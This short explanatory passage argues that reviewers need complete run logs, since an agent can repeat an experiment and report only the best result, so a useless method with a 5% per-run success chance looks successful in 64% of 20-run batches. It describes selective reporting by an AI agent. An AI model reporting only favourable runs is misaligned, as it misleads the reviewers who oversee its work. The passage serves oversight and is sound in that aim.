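Missing logs matter because an agent can run an experiment many times and report only the best result. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking successful in each run, the chance of at least one apparent success in 20 independent runs is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can't tell this from a real discovery. To label the work reliably, the reviewer needs the record of all 20 runs or has to run the experiment again.
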